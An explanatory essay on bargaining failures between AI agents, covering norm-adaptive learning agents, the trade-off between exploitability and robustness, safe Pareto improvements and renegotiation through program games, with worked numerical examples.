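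### Why a confident bargainer might stay out

Once both agents have joined, stepping down protects them from a complete breakdown and gives neither a reason to exaggerate. But an agent may do better by refusing to join. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI system called Friendly shares its designers' goals, and another called Clippy doesn't. Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid it. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that makes conflict less harmful, Friendly has less reason to back down and may demand more, so Clippy stays out.

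The same problem arises for A and B. With no procedure, A should prefer insisting to a safe 5 only if it thinks B will concede with a probability above 80%. If they have agreed to step down when both insist, A gets 4.86 in that case. Insisting is then better for A whenever

6.25q + 4.86(1 − q) > 5,

where q is the probability that B will concede. This is true if q is above about 10%.

Suppose B thinks A is 90% likely to concede without the procedure. B can then expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from insisting. If the procedure leads A to insist, B can get only 3.61 by insisting or 3.75 by conceding. B should therefore refuse to take part, even though the procedure would help both agents in a clash. If B is wrong about A, they may both end up with nothing.

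A might solve this by promising not to demand more if B joins than it would have demanded otherwise. But B would have to verify what A would have demanded in a situation that never occurred. DiGiovanni thinks this is probably harder than verifying other commitments, partly because A may receive new information between making the promise and making its demand. Even if A keeps its promise, joining could weaken B's position if A takes it as a sign that B is afraid of conflict.

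### Agents that can switch standards

A more flexible agent can hold several standards and switch between them when it meets resistance. Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 with small learning programs. They call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. A norm, as they define it, specifies how to behave, how to recognise a violation, and how to punish one.

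They used four games. Two of them, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and each loses points if the other takes a coin of their colour. The other two games have several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently. One is a repeated version of the asymmetric concert game, where Bach gives the players (4, 1) and Stravinsky gives (2, 2).

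The other is a modified coin game with two kinds of coin. The players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the same colour can collect a disagreement coin. The total reward is greatest if they always collect cooperation coins, but one player then benefits more. Under a criterion that also takes equality into account, the player who benefits less may sometimes take a disagreement coin.

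One training method, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, gave each agent an explicit criterion for good outcomes. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that scored well on that criterion and a punishment policy that minimised the other player's reward. It switched to punishment when it detected defection. The other method, learning with opponent-learning awareness, used no explicit criterion. Each agent accounted for how its behaviour would change what the other agent learned.

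Stastny and colleagues then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than jointly trained agents if they used the same criterion, and much worse if they used different ones. In the concert game, agents that learned without an explicit criterion still settled on different concerts in different training runs, so pairs from different runs often failed to coordinate.

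Agents with explicit criteria failed in two ways. In the concert game, they kept following incompatible criteria because they had no way to respond to the disagreement. In the modified coin game, an agent sometimes thought the other was defecting, and punished it, when the other was pursuing a different idea of a good outcome. Two agents could therefore end up in conflict even though both were trying to cooperate.

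The norm-adaptive version starts with a set of criteria and follows one of them. If the other player seems to be following a different criterion, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain in this way.

To measure cooperation, Stastny and colleagues scored a breakdown as 0 and an outcome that was ideal by at least one of the criteria in the experiment as 1. In the modified coin game, two separately trained agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. The table shows what happened when one player was willing to maximise the total and the other was willing to follow the criterion that also values equality. In some cases, one or both accepted either criterion:

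| | Other player accepts only the equality criterion | Other player accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| One player accepts only the total | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| One player accepts both | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making either player flexible prevented most of the failure. In the concert game, the players failed to coordinate only when their sets had no criterion in common.

These were simple agents trained for particular games. The experiment shows that flexibility can prevent breakdowns when both agents understand the game and have a list of possible criteria. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each agent knew the other's rewards, which real negotiators may have reasons to conceal. They also wrote the list of criteria and the switching rule by hand. For future work, they suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind different bargaining solutions and choose between them.

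### How flexibility invites exploitation

Suppose A and B divide ten units repeatedly. A is willing to use either the Kalai-Smorodinsky or the Nash solution, while B accepts only Nash. A starts with Kalai-Smorodinsky, its favourite, and clashes with B. It then chooses at random between the two solutions until its choice matches B's. After two clashes on average, they settle on (5, 5). A avoids endless conflict by being flexible, but B gets its preferred split without changing its standard.

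If both bargainers are flexible and choose between the two solutions at random with equal probability, they are equally likely to settle on either one. After settling, A's average payoff is 5.625 and B's is 4.375. But A could do better by picking the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution 90% of the time. If B still picks each solution half the time, they agree just as quickly, and A's average payoff after settling rises to 6.125.

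B has the same incentive to favour Nash. If both pick their own favourite 90% of the time, they have an 18% chance of matching in each round after the first, compared with 50% before. They are again equally likely to settle on either solution, but they take longer. Stastny and colleagues call this the trade-off between exploitability and robustness, in which a policy that cooperates with more kinds of opponent is also easier to exploit.

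There is a limit on how well two unexploitable agents can do when they follow different norms. If (5, 5) is an equilibrium under B's norm, A can't get more than 5 by following its own norm against B. Otherwise A would have a reason to abandon (5, 5), and it wouldn't be an equilibrium. Likewise, if (6.25, 3.75) is an equilibrium under A's norm, B can't get more than 3.75 by following its own norm against A. So when each agent follows its own norm, they can get at most (5, 3.75). In the concert game, if one player insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, the corresponding limit is (2, 1).

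Communication does not remove this limit. An agent that wants to do better against opponents with other norms has to accept some risk of exploitation. Without special care, agents can also do far worse than the limit allows. Stastny and colleagues show that in some repeated games, two agents whose policies are each ideal by their own criterion can end up punishing each other forever.

A and B would need at least one standard that both are willing to follow, and a way to tell an honest difference over standards from an attempt to cheat. They could also disagree about how to switch standards. Stastny and colleagues allow for higher-order norms that govern such disagreements, but two agents might hold different higher-order norms too. One informal suggestion is that each agent commit to a protocol for agreeing on a description of the problem and then applying a bargaining solution to it, but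 depart from the protocol if the other side gives convincing reasons. Nobody has worked out how to make that exception flexible without letting the other side exploit it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever would have happened without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They wanted to make bargaining failures less harmful without deciding who should concede.

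Suppose A and B agree that if they both insist, they will get (5, 3.75) instead of (0, 0). If each still insists or concedes exactly as before, neither can lose from this agreement, because both get more when they both insist and the other outcomes stay the same.

But insisting would no longer be risky. A would get 6.25 or 5 by insisting and 5 by conceding, while B would get 5 or 3.75 by insisting and 3.75 by conceding. Both would therefore always insist, leaving A with 5 and B with 3.75. If B would have conceded without the agreement, A loses 1.25 units, so the change isn't safe.

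Oesterheld and Conitzer address this by having each party send a representative to bargain on its behalf. The parties instruct the representatives to play a modified game, without telling them whom to give way to. The modified game has the same structure as the original, but the outcome that replaces a clash does less damage to the parties. Here, A and B could instruct their representatives to treat (5, 3.75) as worth zero to both sides. The representatives would then have the same reasons to insist or concede as before.

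If representatives treat games with the same structure in the same way, A and B will do at least as well as they would have otherwise, and they don't need to estimate how likely a clash is. If both representatives are certain to insist, A and B get (5, 3.75) instead of nothing. In the equilibrium described earlier, clashes happen 5% of the time, and replacing those clashes with (5, 3.75) raises A's average payoff from 5 to 5.25 and B's from 3.75 to about 3.94.

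The parties still have to agree on which improvement to make. The outcome (5, 3.75) wastes 1.25 units, so both agents could gain by replacing a clash with a Pareto-optimal outcome, but A might propose (6.25, 3.75) and B might propose (5, 5). They must also be able to bind their representatives and check each other's instructions. If B's representative secretly knows that a clash is harmless, it will insist more often.

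DiGiovanni calls safe Pareto improvements the closest thing he knows to a solution to bargaining problems between highly capable agents, though he doesn't think they are a complete one. The example of Friendly and Clippy shows why, since an agent that expects the other side to yield will take part in one only if doing so doesn't make the other side bolder.

### When each agent gains by joining

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé asked when an agent would choose such a procedure for itself. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program might claim 6.25 for A but offer to renegotiate if this claim would lead to a clash.

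Players with different decision theories can use such programs. DiGiovanni points out in his earlier essay that a CDT agent can submit a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if the other program has the same code. The other program reads the code and responds to it, so the effect is causal. More flexible versions can recognise cooperation without requiring identical code. But A's program could still accept only one Pareto-optimal outcome and B's program only another.

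DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a clash. If the two sets overlap, the programs can move to an outcome in both, so the players don't have to agree on one particular improvement in advance.

They found that, under certain assumptions about a player's beliefs, the player always prefers a program willing to renegotiate. Roughly, the player must not expect its willingness to renegotiate to make the other side's original demand more aggressive. Clippy thought this condition would fail. An agent that expects the other side to respond by demanding more may still have a reason to stay out of renegotiation.

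Under similar assumptions, each player also prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. If both act on this preference, each gets at least that payoff, even if their original demands were incompatible.

The value of this guarantee depends on the problem. In the concert game, the lowest Pareto-optimal payoffs are 2 for one player and 1 for the other, so the players avoid a complete breakdown. In the ten-unit problem, the Pareto-optimal splits run from (4, 6) to (10, 0), so A is guaranteed 4 but B is guaranteed nothing. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee the players more than this. B might still get a good deal, depending on which outcomes A's program accepts.
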